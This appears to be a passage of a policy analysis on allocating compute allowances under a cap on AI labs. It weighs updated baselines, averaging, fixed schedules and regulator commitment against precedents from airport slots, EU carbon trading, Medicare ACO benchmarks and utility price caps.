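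Regulators can also lend out idle rights without penalizing the holder. In 2021 the EU let airlines return up to half of their slot series before the summer season. Coordinators could give those slots to other airlines for the summer, and the original airlines got them back the next year. Hong Kong's temporary transfers worked similarly. An AI regulator could lend out unused allowance on the same terms, but it would lose the slowdown that leaving the allowance idle would have brought, and a lab might not want a rival to use its allowance.

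### Filling idle chips

A lab can keep its chips busy much more easily than an airline can use an airport slot. The airline has to find a plane, a crew and fuel, and anyone can count the passengers. The lab can repeat an experiment with a different random starting point, test a hundred settings where ten would do, generate training data for later, or have its models reason longer about each problem.

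None of these is obviously waste. Researchers repeat experiments for good reasons, and most experiments fail to produce anything useful even when nobody is trying to inflate usage. Liebman and Mahoney could detect bad spending because the government rated the projects, but a lab's thousands of small jobs have no such ratings, and a log of chip-hours would show only that the chips were busy.

Overuse would also be cheap. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or very roughly a kilowatt with cooling, which costs about 10 cents an hour at ordinary electricity prices. Suppose a firm has 100,000 of these chips and an allowance to run them all year, but needs only 70% of it. Using the other 30% would take 263 million chip-hours and about $26 million of electricity. With λ = 0.5 and no trading, leaving that 30% unused would lose the firm five times as many chip-hours in future allowances. If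 each future chip-hour is worth even $1 more than it costs to run, the $26 million of electricity protects about $1.3 billion in value.

Some of the extra use could be worth having. A lab could cut its prices and sell the spare compute to customers, as an airline fills a plane with cheap seats. But if the allowance covers only research, or customers don't want more, the obvious thing to run is whatever is next on the researchers' list. Filling the chips with extra capabilities research is worse than wasting fuel on a half-empty flight, because it speeds up the progress that the cap is meant to slow.

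### The price of a safety pause

How much a firm loses by pausing for safety tests depends on the margin in the rule. The table again uses the example of the firm that needs only 70 of its 100 units for one year, with no trading. For the slot rule, it treats the firm's allowance as a single series of slots.

| Rule | Use that keeps all 100 units | Worthless units needed to get there | Next allowance if it uses only 70 |
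|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold, as for slots | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% threshold, as in Hong Kong | 95 | 25 | 70 |
| λ = 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 85 |

Under the slot rule, a firm needs to waste the least compute to protect its allowance, but the penalty for falling short is by far the worst, so the firm would certainly pay for the last 10 units. A regulator could soften the penalty by dividing the allowance into blocks, as airports do with series of slots.

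Shorter pauses may not reduce the next allowance if the rule has a 20% margin. Shutting down every chip for six weeks would cut a firm's use for the year by 11.5%, well within that margin. Under the Hong Kong rule, the same pause would cut its next allowance by 11.5%, and with λ = 0.5 by about half as much. It would also fail an 80% test applied every three months, because six weeks is 46% of a quarter.

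Slot rules also excuse some pauses. An airline keeps its slots if unforeseeable circumstances outside its control ground the type of aircraft it uses. A lab that a regulator ordered to stop could probably claim a similar exemption, but one that chose to stop as a precaution could not. Anthropic's six-week delay to its pretraining would not qualify, because by Amodei's account no incident forced it. A compute rule with the same exemption would reward labs that wait for something to go wrong.

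British officials considered accepting more excuses from airlines in 2026 but decided that this would be too inflexible, so they let airlines hand back slots without giving a reason. A similar right for AI firms would let a firm with 100 units hand back 10, and it would then have to use 72 units, which is 80% of the remaining 90. A firm that needs 70 would have to waste two units instead of 10 to keep its allowance. A lab that stopped everything for half a year would still be far below the threshold.

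## Does averaging or delaying the baseline remove the incentive?

A lab that pauses for half a year fails almost any test that looks at that year alone. A regulator could be more forgiving by averaging use over several years (an averaged baseline) or by using an earlier year and ignoring the most recent ones (a lagged baseline). Both rules also weaken the incentive to inflate this year's use, because the lab waits longer for its reward.

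Neither averaging nor delaying the baseline removes the incentive. Under both rules, one extra unit of use today still adds one full unit to the firm's future allowance, and the delay reduces the value of that unit only through discounting.

### What waiting costs a firm

Suppose again that firms can trade allowances at a steady price and that the discount rate is 10%. Under a one-year baseline (λ = 1 in the earlier formula), the return on use is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

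Under a five-year average, an extra unit of use today adds a fifth of a unit to each of the next five allowances:

return on use = (1/5) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) = 3.79/5 = 0.76

With a ten-year average, the firm gets a tenth of a unit in each of ten years, which are together worth 6.14/10, or 0.61. If the regulator keeps the one-year baseline but delays it by three more years, each allowance equals the firm's use four years earlier. The extra unit comes back in full after four years and is worth 1/1.1⁴, or 0.68.

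To cut the return to half, the regulator would have to average over about 15 years, which is longer than OpenAI has existed.

| Rule | Steady price | Price rises 5% a year | Steady price, 30% yearly chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year baseline | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Five-year average | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Ten-year average | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| One-year baseline, delayed three more years | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

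A rising allowance price removes much of the benefit of averaging or delaying the baseline, because allowances that arrive later are worth more. If the price rises as fast as the discount rate, the return is 1 under every rule in the table, so averaging does not reduce the incentive.

Averaging and delay work much better if firms doubt that the cap will last. With a 30% chance of repeal each year, the cap has only a 24% chance of surviving the four years that a firm must wait under the delayed baseline.

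### One slack year without trading

Averaging helps more when a firm can't buy allowances, but a slack year still permanently lowers its allowance. Suppose the regulator uses a three-year average, and the firm uses 70 of its 100 units for one year but wants all 100 afterwards.

The first allowance after the slack year is the mean of 100, 100 and 70, which is 90. The firm uses all of it. The next allowance is the mean of 100, 70 and 90, or 86.7, and the one after that is the mean of 70, 90 and 86.7, or 82.2. The slack year then drops out of the average, and the allowance recovers to 86.3. But the firm's use in the later years was also low because of the slack year, so the allowance never gets back to 100. It goes to 85.1, then 84.5, and settles at 85.

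A weighted sum of the last three years' use gives that number. The weights are 3 for the latest year, 2 for the year before and 1 for the year before that, so after the slack year the sum is 3 × 70 + 2 × 100 + 1 × 100 = 510. The sum stays the same as long as the firm uses its whole allowance. When a new year arrives, each old year's weight falls by one, which lowers the sum by the total of the last three years' use. The new year's use is the mean of those three years and has a weight of 3, so it adds the same amount back. Once use has settled at some level x, the sum is 6x, so x is 510 / 6 = 85.

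With an N-year average, the weights run from N down to 1 and add up to N(N+1)/2. The slack year starts with a weight of N, so the permanent loss is:

30 × N ÷ [N(N+1)/2] = 30 × 2/(N+1)

The firm permanently loses 30 units a year under a one-year baseline, 10 under a five-year average and about 5.5 under a ten-year average.

Under the delayed baseline, the firm's allowance stays at 100 for three years, drops to 70 in the fourth, and then returns to 100. Because the firm used only 70 in the fourth year, its allowance drops to 70 again in the eighth, and every four years after that.

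The present value of these losses can be calculated from the return on use, R. A firm that leaves a unit idle loses R units of future allowance. It would have used those units too, and each would have earned another R units, so the total loss is R + R² + R³ + …, or R/(1−R). This is 10 units for each idle unit under a one-year baseline, 3.1 under a five-year average, 2.2 under the delayed baseline and 1.6 under a ten-year average.

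A ten-year average cuts the penalty for a pause by more than four fifths, but the remaining penalty is still large compared with the cost of filling idle chips. If a future chip-hour is worth $1 more than it costs to run, an hour of worthless work protects about $1.60 in future value and uses about 10 cents of electricity. Even with a 30% yearly chance of repeal, that hour still protects about 21 cents.

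### When allowances have to grow

AI firms' use of compute has been growing fast, so a regulator that wanted only to slow the growth might set each firm's allowance at a multiple of its past use. If the allowance is twice last year's use, using one more unit today adds two units to next year's allowance. At a 10% discount rate, those are worth 2/1.1, or about 1.8 units today.

When the return is above 1, a firm that uses an allowance gets back more than the allowance's price. If the price is $6, a firm that uses one more allowance on a worthless job gets back almost $11, and makes money as long as running the job costs less than about $5, so nobody would sell at that price. The return drops below 1 only if the price falls by more than 45% a year, and if the price halves every year, the return is back at 0.91. A doubling supply might well push the price down that quickly, but only if demand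 for compute grows more slowly than the cap.

Averaging can strengthen the incentive when use is growing quickly. If a firm's use doubles every year and reached 100 last year, its five-year average is only 38.75, so an allowance of 200 next year requires multiplying the average by about 5.2. Each extra unit of use then adds slightly more than one unit to each of the next five allowances, and at a steady price the return is 3.9. If the price halves every year, the return is 0.84, not much below the 0.91 of the one-year baseline, because last year's use makes up more than half of the average.

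A regulator can avoid this by adding an amount for growth that is set outside the rule, as Weitzman's planner did, instead of multiplying past use by a growth factor. But it is hard to decide how much to add for firms of very different sizes.

### Who pays when the total is fixed

When the total is fixed and returns on use are equal, updating raises the price of allowances but leaves firms running roughly the same jobs. It multiplies the price by 1/(1−R), which is 11 for a one-year baseline, 4.1 for a five-year average, 3.2 for the delayed baseline and 2.6 for a ten-year average. Lengthening the average therefore mostly lowers the price of allowances.

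In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Lange and Böhringer (2003) worked out which rules are best in a two-period model of a carbon market. Grandfathering means giving out free allowances based on past emissions. They distinguish closed markets, where trade among the firms sets the price, from small open markets, where the price is set outside the market.

In an open market, the ideal rule ignores everything a firm did in the first period. If that rule isn't feasible, the best rule generally uses both past emissions and past output, much as an efficient tax system sets different rates for different goods. In a closed market, the best rule doesn't use past output. It gives each firm allowances in proportion to its past emissions, plus an amount the firm can't influence.

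If updating allowances based on emissions gives every firm the same discount on emitting, the allowance price rises and cancels the discount. Updating based on output subsidizes production, and the allowance price can't cancel that subsidy. A compute regulator with a hard cap and free trading would therefore do less harm by updating on chip-hours than on, say, the number of customer queries a firm answers.

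The result depends on the total being fixed. Sterner and Muller (2007), in *Output and abatement effects of allocation readjustment in permit trade*, concentrate on markets where the total isn't fixed or enforcement is lax. In their model, a firm chooses how much to produce, which inputs to use and how much to spend on cutting emissions. As in the model of Neuhoff and colleagues, emitting a tonne now earns free allowances later, which lowers the net cost of emitting it. Sterner and Muller add that if the price rises fast enough, the net cost falls to zero and the firm has no reason to cut emissions. They also considered baselines that average several past periods, but dismissed them in a footnote as adding nothing qualitatively new, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

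They had reasons to expect lax enforcement. France and Germany had broken the euro's limit on government deficits in 2003, and neither had paid a fine. Sterner and Muller thought governments that had not enforced that rule against each other might not enforce carbon limits either.

A fixed total can also fail to neutralise the incentive. *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* shows that the cheapest way of meeting the cap may be unattainable if the cost of cutting emissions grows too quickly. This is probably because the price of an allowance has to cover its value in use this year plus the discounted price of the allowance it will earn next year, which includes the value of the following year's allowance, and so on. If the value of a unit of compute grows by 10% a year, these terms never shrink, and in a permanent scheme no price is high enough to balance supply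 and demand. Averaging doesn't help, because the return reaches 1 at the same rate of growth.

The same paper found that a price cap changes when firms make their cuts. A regulator capping compute might promise to sell extra allowances at $5 as a safety valve. With a five-year average baseline, the allowance price would reach $5 as soon as a unit of compute was worth $1.21 to firms, so the regulator would start loosening the cap long before it intended.

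*Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, by Rosendahl and Storrøsten, found that updating leaves the incentives to enter and exit the same as with a fixed baseline. This holds even though a high allowance price costs established firms little, since they get most of their allowances free, while new firms have to buy theirs. Under updating, existing firms receive free allowances for their old emissions over a shorter time, but allowance prices are higher by just enough to make up for it.

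That equivalence presumably requires new firms to raise money as cheaply as old ones. With a one-year baseline, the net cost of using an allowance is 2.5 times as high for a start-up that pays 30% a year for capital as for a company that pays 10%. A five-year average reduces the ratio to 2.1, and a ten-year average to 1.8. Averaging therefore helps start-ups somewhat, even when the total is fixed.

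### Free allowances in Europe

The European carbon market has used several of these rules over the past twenty years. Most American programmes based large emitters' allowances on a historic baseline that lasted up to thirty years, as Neuhoff and colleagues point out, while European governments planned from the start to revise theirs.

Sterner and Muller explain why a fixed baseline was hard to defend in Europe. Most countries gave free allowances to new plants and took them away from plants that closed. An existing plant that expanded could object to getting less than a new plant of the same size. The same argument will come up under any compute cap that gives allowances to new labs, and it pushes the regulator towards basing allowances on recent use.

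Companies must now buy most allowances at auction, but industries that compete with foreign producers still get many of theirs free. A cement plant's free allowances depend on its output multiplied by a benchmark for emissions per tonne. The benchmark reflects the cleanest 10% of producers in each sector, according to the European Commission (2026).

The rule updates on production, while the cap applies to emissions. A plant that finds a cleaner way to make the same amount therefore keeps its allowances and can sell the surplus. In Sterner and Muller's model, updating on emissions is the only form of updating that weakens the incentive to clean up. A compute rule that updates on chip-hours bases future allowances on the same quantity it limits, so a lab that learned to do the same work with half the chips would lose allowance.

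### Cement plants and the 50% line

From 2013 the EU adjusted each plant's free allowances in steps. A plant that produced at least 50% of its historic level got its full allocation the next year. A plant between 25% and 50% got half, one between 10% and 25% got a quarter, and one below 10% got nothing. The EU did this to stop giving allowances to plants that were barely running.

Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied how 246 plants responded in 2012, the first year that counted. The plants make clinker, the intermediate product that causes most of cement's emissions. In their example, a plant with a historic level of a million tonnes would otherwise produce 400,000. If it makes 100,000 tonnes more, it reaches 50% of that level and keeps free allowances worth about €2.9 million at the carbon price of the time, while the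 extra emissions cost it only €0.64 million.

Cement demand had collapsed in much of Europe, so many plants were close to a threshold. In the countries with the deepest slump, 50 of 117 plants should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Plants bunched just above the 25% and 50% thresholds, but there is no such bunching in the estimate of what they would have produced without the rule.

Branger and colleagues estimate the excess at 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, or 5% of EU output, which added 5.8 million tonnes of CO₂. Greek output was 56% higher than it would otherwise have been, and Spanish output 28% higher.

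Some companies moved production between their own plants. One company in Portugal raised output at one plant from 34% to 64% of its historic level while output at its other two fell, and all three ended the year above 50%. Other companies exported clinker to Latin America and Africa or put more of it into each tonne of cement, which made the cement more polluting. Company executives confirmed these practices in interviews for an earlier study.

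The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of what each plant would have done in 2012 without the rule. The 95% range for the excess runs from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. Branger and colleagues also assume that the rule had no effect on cement prices or consumption, and say they lack the model and data to test how much this matters. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, given the interviews and the bunching above each threshold.

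Branger and colleagues report in the published version that the steps cut free allocation to the sector by only 4%, whereas a rule in direct proportion to output would have cut it by 32%. They recommend the proportional rule for cement. That rule suits a sector where the allocation depends on tonnes produced and the cap is on carbon, but a compute regulator that copied it with chip-hours would have a one-year baseline, with a return on use of 0.91.

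An AI regulator could prevent one of the cement companies' tactics. They shifted production between plants because each plant had its own allocation. A single allowance for the whole firm would remove the reason to do this, provided the regulator counts subsidiaries and affiliates together.

### The 15% rule in 2026

Since 2021 the EU has used a two-year average with a margin. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019) gives preventing "manipulation or abuse" as one of its reasons. Each year, officials compare the mean of a plant's last two years of activity with its historic level. (They do this separately for each part of a plant that has its own benchmark.) The rule then works as follows:

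- If the gap is 15% or less, the plant gets its original allocation.
- If the gap is more than 15%, the allocation changes by the exact percentage, up or down.
- After that, the allocation changes again only when the gap moves into a different 5% band, such as from 15–20% to 20–25%.
- If the gap returns to 15% or less, the original allocation returns too.

With the margin, a firm near its historic level gains nothing from a small amount of extra use, which averaging alone cannot achieve. Larger amounts still earn extra allowances. Suppose a firm with a historic level of 100 can buy allowances and uses 131 for one year. Its two-year mean is 115.5, so it gets 15.5 extra units in each of the next two years, and the return on the 31 units of extra use is 0.87. If it uses 130 instead, it gets no extra units.

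Under the EU rule, the firm that needs only 70 units in one year would keep its full allowance of 100, because the mean of 100 and 70 is 85, exactly 15% below the historic level.

If the firm uses 69 units in the slack year, the two-year mean is 84.5 and its allowance drops to 84.5. If it can't trade, it can't use more than that, so the mean falls to 76.75 the year after, and its allowance eventually settles at about 79. It can never regain its original allowance, because that would take a two-year mean of at least 85. Using 70 units instead of 69 in the slack year would therefore have saved it about 21 units of allowance a year, permanently. European plants avoid this problem because they can buy allowances and produce as much as they like. A regulator that forbade trading in compute would have to give firms some other way to regain their allowances.

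*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* changed parts of the rule for allocations from January 2026. It raised the smallest adjustment officials will make from 100 allowances to 300, but kept the two-year mean, the 15% trigger and the 5% bands.

Plants whose allocation depends on how much heat or fuel they use could once gain by wasting it. Now, when such a plant goes outside the 15% margin, officials calculate how much heat it would have used to make this year's products at its historic efficiency, and adjust the allocation on that basis. Burning more fuel per tonne no longer raises the plant's allocation, and burning less doesn't lower it. A compute regulator could in principle do the same by multiplying a lab's output by a fixed amount of compute per unit. That might work for customer queries, which firms already count and bill, but nobody has a unit of output for research.

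In a new plant's first two years, its free allowances depend on what it produces in each of those years, so its reward for producing more comes immediately instead of a year later. Industry representatives told Branger and colleagues that, had the cement market been growing, this rule might have caused more distortion than the steps, because a new plant would produce as much as it could while officials were setting its baseline. That warning probably matters more for AI, where many labs are new.

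EU officials also revise the benchmarks every five years. They adopted the values for 2026 to 2030 on 26 June 2026, and on 17 July the Commission proposed changing those for heat and fuel (European Parliament, 2026). Each revision applies to whole groups of plants, so a single plant has little influence over it. For some industries, the EU is phasing out free allocation and phasing in a charge on the carbon content of imports to replace it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

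### What averaging is good for

Averaging spreads a shock over several years. With a five-year average and trading, the firm that used 70 units has to buy six extra units a year for five years, instead of 30 in one year. The present value of the loss drops only from 27 units to 23, but six units a year are much easier to find than 30 at once, especially if few firms are selling.

Averaging also makes it harder to gain much from inflating a single year. To raise its next allowance by 10 units, a firm needs 10 extra units of use that year under a one-year baseline and 50 under a five-year average. It may not have enough chips for 50. Filling idle chips costs little, but once they are all busy the firm has to rent more, so each extra unit costs more. Averaging protects the regulator best when firms want to inflate one particular year, such as the last one before a review. It does little about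 a firm that uses 10 units too many every year, because its five-year average also ends up 10 units too high.

A median would protect a lab that pauses better than a mean would. If a lab's use over the last five years was 100, 100, 100, 100 and 70, the median is 100, and the lab loses nothing from the slack year, with or without trading. The EU set its baselines for 2013 to 2020 using the median of 2005 to 2008 or of 2009 to 2010, whichever was higher. But a median doesn't remove the incentive for a growing lab to overuse compute. When its use rises every year, each year is the median once, so an extra unit of use adds a full unit to its allowance three years later. The return is 0.75, almost the same as with a five-year average.

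All of these rules also make allowances fit firms' needs less well when those needs change quickly. A firm that doubles its use every year and needs 200 units next year would get about 39 from a five-year average and 12.5 from a one-year baseline delayed by three more years. A firm that lost half its customers would keep most of its old allowance for years. Averaging over more years weakens the ratchet effect, but it also moves the allowance further from the firm's current needs, which updating is meant to track.

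## What does a fixed schedule give up, and can a regulator keep to it?

Averaging and delay weaken the ratchet effect by making a firm wait for its reward. An exogenous schedule, which sets a path of allowances that the firm cannot change, removes the reward. In the formula λ/(r+λ), λ is zero, so the return on use is zero at any discount rate, however fast the allowance price rises. The firm that needs only 70 of its 100 units this year gets the same allowance next year as it would if it used all 100, so it has no reason to run worthless jobs.

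A fixed schedule has costs of its own, though, and it works only while firms believe that the regulator will stick to it.

### Leaving the firm's conduct out

A regulator can build such a schedule from a closed base period. It takes each firm's compute use in a year that ended before anyone expected a cap, and uses that to publish allowances for the next ten years, perhaps falling by 5% a year. A firm's allowance still depends on its past use, but the firm can't raise it by using more compute now.

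An auction needs no baseline, because the regulator sells the year's allowances and each firm bids for as many as it wants, whatever it used last year. The price shows how scarce compute is without anyone looking at firms' records. Firms would resist, because they would have to pay for what a baseline gives them free. If the last chip-hour is worth $1 more than it costs to run, a firm running 100,000 H100-equivalents all year would pay about $876 million. The richest firm might also buy more than it needs, to keep compute from its rivals. A limit on how much any firm can buy would prevent that, but a limit that rose with past use would bring back the ratchet effect.

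The regulator can also use other firms' data to set a firm's allowance, but if the average includes the firm's own use, the firm keeps some incentive to use more. Suppose four firms of equal size each get an allowance next year equal to the average use of all four. If one firm uses an extra unit and the others don't change, its allowance rises by a quarter of a unit, worth 0.23 units today. Under a one-year baseline, its allowance would rise by a whole unit, worth 0.91 units today, so a quarter of the incentive remains.

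Averaging only the other three firms' use solves this if firms can trade at a steady price. Without trading, a firm's use still affects its own later allowance. An extra unit of use raises each rival's allowance by a third of a unit, the rivals use what they get, and a year later their higher use raises the first firm's allowance. If every firm uses its full allowance from then on, each firm's allowance eventually settles a quarter of a unit higher. A firm that leaves 30 units idle for one year eventually loses 7.5 units a year, and so does each of its rivals. The present value of its own loss is about 70 units, compared with 75 if its own use had been in the average. To prevent this feedback, the regulator would need data from firms that the cap doesn't cover.

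### What the schedule costs

Under a fixed schedule, allowances match firms' needs less well as some firms grow and others shrink. Trading limits the damage because a growing firm can buy a shrinking one's spare units. The schedule then has more effect on what each firm pays than on how much compute it uses.

New firms are worse off, because they get no allowances under a closed base period. The regulator could hold back a reserve for them, say 10% of the total, but would need a rule for dividing it. If firms get what their business plans call for, they will exaggerate their plans. If every new firm gets the same starting amount, a large lab can set up subsidiaries to collect it several times. Basing the amount on a new firm's early use would reward it for inflating that use, the same risk as with new cement plants in Europe. Selling the reserve avoids these problems, but start-ups then need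 the cash to buy allowances.

For safety, the main drawback of a fixed schedule is that it doesn't adjust to better algorithms. Suppose the regulator cuts every allowance by 20% a year while researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year. Firms can then do 1.6 times as much each year as the year before, and more than ten times as much after five years, even though the cap keeps tightening. The regulator could build the expected progress into the schedule by halving allowances every year. But if researchers cut the compute needed by two thirds a year, firms could do 7.6 times as much after five years as the regulator intended. If researchers cut it by only a third a year, firms could do less than a quarter as much as intended.

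### Should the regulator use some of what it learns?

The example of firms that need 60 or 100 units is the best argument for keeping some updating. When firms couldn't trade, a regulator that could keep its word did best with λ = 0.55, which got 22 units back from each low-need firm with no waste. Under a fixed schedule, those firms would keep the units, which they probably don't need.

That result depends on how much it costs to fake a high need. The 0.55 is the $1 cost of a worthless unit divided by the $1.82 it protects. If waste costs only the electricity, about 10 cents, the highest safe λ falls to 0.055, and the firm that used 60 units must get almost 98. That leaves the regulator little to learn from. The regulator would also need to know both dollar figures for every firm, since a λ slightly above the limit brings the waste back. With trading, it has even less reason to update, because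 firms that need more units can buy them.

A stronger argument for updating is that a rule adjusting allowances slightly each year might last longer than a fixed schedule. Allowances that no longer fit anyone's needs draw complaints, and complaints lead governments to reopen schedules. Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, offers some evidence on this.

### Medicare's moving benchmarks

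Since 2012 doctors and hospitals have been able to form accountable care organisations (ACOs). Medicare still pays them for each service, but it sets each ACO a benchmark for yearly spending per patient. An ACO that spends less keeps up to half of the difference under the basic contract, or up to three quarters if it agrees to cover part of any overspending.

Medicare resets the benchmark at the start of each agreement from the ACO's own recent spending, so an ACO that saves money faces a lower benchmark later. Agreements starting since 2019 last five years, and only the last three count towards the next benchmark (Cappello 2025, *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*). A dollar saved in the final year therefore lowers the benchmark by a third of a dollar in each of the next five years. At a 10% discount rate, an ACO that keeps half its savings gains 50 cents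 now and loses 63 cents later, before any other adjustment. Savings in the first two years don't affect the next benchmark, so the ACO keeps its 50 cents without a later loss.

ACOs seem to respond to the difference. Cappello found that their savings rate was 0.94 percentage points higher in years that didn't count toward the benchmark, an increase equal to about 40% of the average rate. When ACOs used an earlier option to postpone their reset by a year, the increase in the extra year was larger, at 1.8 points. The effect is clear only in comparisons of each ACO with itself over time. The years that don't count also come at the beginning of an agreement, so anything else that makes those years easier would exaggerate the effect. Using a model, Cappello estimates that Medicare would spend $104 less per patient each year, about 1%, if an ACO's own spending no longer fed directly into its benchmark.

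Medicare tried to weaken the link by blending average spending in the ACO's region, a peer baseline, into the benchmark. An ACO whose patients already cost less than the regional average then gets a higher benchmark and can earn a bonus without changing anything. Cappello estimates that the adjustment more than tripled the odds of leaving the programme for ACOs whose benchmarks it lowered, and barely changed them for ACOs whose benchmarks it raised. A compute regulator that gave every firm the industry average would likewise give spare units to firms that need few and leave others short, though firms couldn't leave a compulsory cap as easily.

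Some ACOs also treat so many of their region's patients that they pull its average down themselves. *Calendar Year (CY) 2023 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2022), a summary by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists this among the reasons for changing the method again. The summary mentions the combined effect of several ACOs as well as the effect of one, much as in the example of the four firms.

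CMS made two changes for agreements starting in 2024 or later. It began adding part of an ACO's past savings, initially half, back to the ACO's next benchmark. In the example above, this cuts the later loss from 63 cents to 32. CMS also added a growth factor, which its actuaries project in advance and fix for the full five-year agreement. The factor made up a third of the yearly update, and the other two thirds still followed actual national and regional spending. CMS kept the right to reduce the factor's weight if "unforeseen circumstances" arose.

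According to NAACOS's *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026), the projection missed actual spending growth by 94% in 2024, the first year. Even after CMS reduced the factor's weight, ACOs lost $187 million in shared savings. The projection was well short again in 2025, and NAACOS, the ACOs' trade association, warned that this could cost its members more than $700 million. NAACOS was campaigning for a change, so its figures probably show the problem at its worst.

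CMS (2026) proposed limits on the error in July. For new agreements, the factor would have to fall between 1 point below and 1.5 points above actual national growth. For agreements already under way, CMS would apply only the lower limit, and retroactively. It postponed the 2025 settlement until November so that the change could apply. The proposal would also raise the share of past savings that goes back into the benchmark from 50% to 75%, which would cut the later loss in the example to 16 cents.

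Payerchin (2026) reports in *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* that the final rule in November adopted limits on the factor and the 75% share. Not every ACO gained, because CMS also cut the regional adjustment for some successful ACOs. CMS had already revised its reset method in 2016 to encourage continued investment (CMS, 2016), so an ACO that has stayed since the early years has seen the rule for updating its benchmark change several times.

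In the example, returning past savings weakens the ratchet effect and lets an ACO keep some of its reward without CMS having to predict anything. The preset factor did worse because it depended on a forecast. Health care spending is much easier to forecast than progress in AI algorithms, and that forecast still failed within a year. CMS corrected agreements already under way only in the direction that helped ACOs. An AI regulator could expect similar pressure, since firms would complain about a schedule that turned out too tight but not about one that turned out too loose. Repeated corrections would then loosen the cap over time.

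A preset factor also rewards firms for timing the start of their agreements. An ACO that starts in a year with a high projection keeps that projection for five years. In slides for its members, NAACOS (2024) asked whether to renew now or wait for a better trend, and listed past projections ranging from 2.8% to 6.9% a year. It concluded that timing will be difficult and that the factor's small weight limits the gain. A compute regulator can prevent this by starting every firm's schedule on the same date.

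### What happens just before a review

Price caps on utilities are an example of a schedule that is fixed for a few years and then reset. The regulator sets the highest price a company may charge, and the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs until the next review. British regulators have used price caps since the 1980s and generally reset them about every five years.

If the new price depends on the company's latest costs, the value of a cost cut to the company depends heavily on when it makes the cut. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent cut at the start of a five-year cap is worth 4.2 times the yearly saving, because the company keeps the saving for all five years. The same cut in the final year is worth only 1.0 times the yearly saving, but if the company waits one more year, until the new cap has started, the cut is worth 3.8 times the yearly saving.

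Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found a pattern like this among Chile's electricity distributors. Reported costs fell relative to revenues after price caps came in, but the strong early reductions reversed every four years, when the regulator held its reviews. They suggest that the companies may have been behaving strategically. The ratio of costs to revenues is a rough measure, since it also rises when revenue falls, and companies can shift reported costs between years without wasting anything. Still, it is hard to explain the four-year timing by chance.

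A compute cap with five-year schedules would have the same weakness if the regulator reset it based on recent use. The table shows the return on compute use in each year of the schedule, assuming allowances trade at a steady price and the discount rate is 10%.

| Use that sets the next five-year allowance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five years, averaged | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
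| Last three years, averaged | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Last year only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.79 |
| None (closed base period) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row but the last, a firm that uses one extra unit in each of the five years gets five extra units in the next period. A longer schedule only moves the incentive into the years that count toward the next allocation. If only the last year counts, a firm gets back almost four times an allowance's price by using it, and could afford to buy other firms' allowances and use them on worthless jobs. Even if all five years are averaged, the firm gets back more than half the price.

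### How much doubt is too much

Firms may not believe a regulator that announces it will never reset allowances. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance each year that it will scrap the schedule and reset every allowance to the latest year's use. Weitzman showed that only the average λ matters, so a 10% chance of a full reset has the same effect as λ = 0.1.

| Yearly chance of a reset | Return on use, with trading | Loss per idle unit, without trading |
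|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

If firms trust a regulator to keep its promise nine years in ten, a fixed schedule removes only a little under half of the incentive to inflate use that a one-year baseline would create. Without trading, the schedule works only if firms trust the regulator almost completely. If a future chip-hour is worth $1 more than it costs to run, and filling an idle hour costs 10 cents, firms will fill their idle chips whenever they see more than a 1% chance each year that the regulator will break its promise. Much of the benefit of a fixed schedule therefore depends on what stops the regulator from changing it.

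### Ways to bind a regulator

Putting the schedule in a statute stops an official from changing it alone, but a later legislature can rewrite it. Under a treaty, foreign governments would also object to a change. Neither helps if nobody enforces it, as Sterner and Muller's example of the euro's deficit limits suggests. Both are also slow to change when the schedule is wrong, so an AI cap could stay in place for years after better algorithms have made it meaningless.

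Courts usually hold private companies to their contracts, but they tend to let a public agency revise its policies as long as it follows the proper procedure, so firms get less protection than one might expect. *Fragile Commitments*, a 1992 article, treats utility regulation as a game among investors, consumers and the regulator. It notes that economists' models of regulation often stress the harm done when a regulator knows less than the firm and can't commit to a policy.

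If a regulator publishes its formula, anyone can recalculate the allowances and see whether it kept its promise. But the broader the formula's exceptions, the less it binds the regulator. Medicare's formula was public, but a clause that was also public let CMS depart from it.

Governments often give such decisions to an independent body, which has less reason to please ministers before an election but can still be tempted to act on new information. In 1995 Britain's electricity regulator, which was independent of ministers, reopened the distribution companies' price caps within months of setting them. A takeover battle had shown how much cash one of the companies could promise its shareholders, and the regulator learned from this that the caps had been too generous. A body with a narrower job, such as publishing the schedule and correcting errors in the chip conversion ratios, would have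 less reason to revise allowances.

Longer periods mean fewer reviews, which give a regulator fewer chances to break its promise. Medicare is lengthening its periods further with LEAD, a voluntary programme that starts in January 2027 and runs for ten years without resetting benchmarks, according to CMS's *LEAD Model Overview*. Each ACO keeps one fixed baseline throughout, according to the law firm Benesch's summary, *CMS Bets on the Long Game with 10‑Year LEAD ACO Model* (2026). CMS put limits on the forecast's error into LEAD from the start, as NAACOS points out, so it seems to have learned from the shared savings programme.

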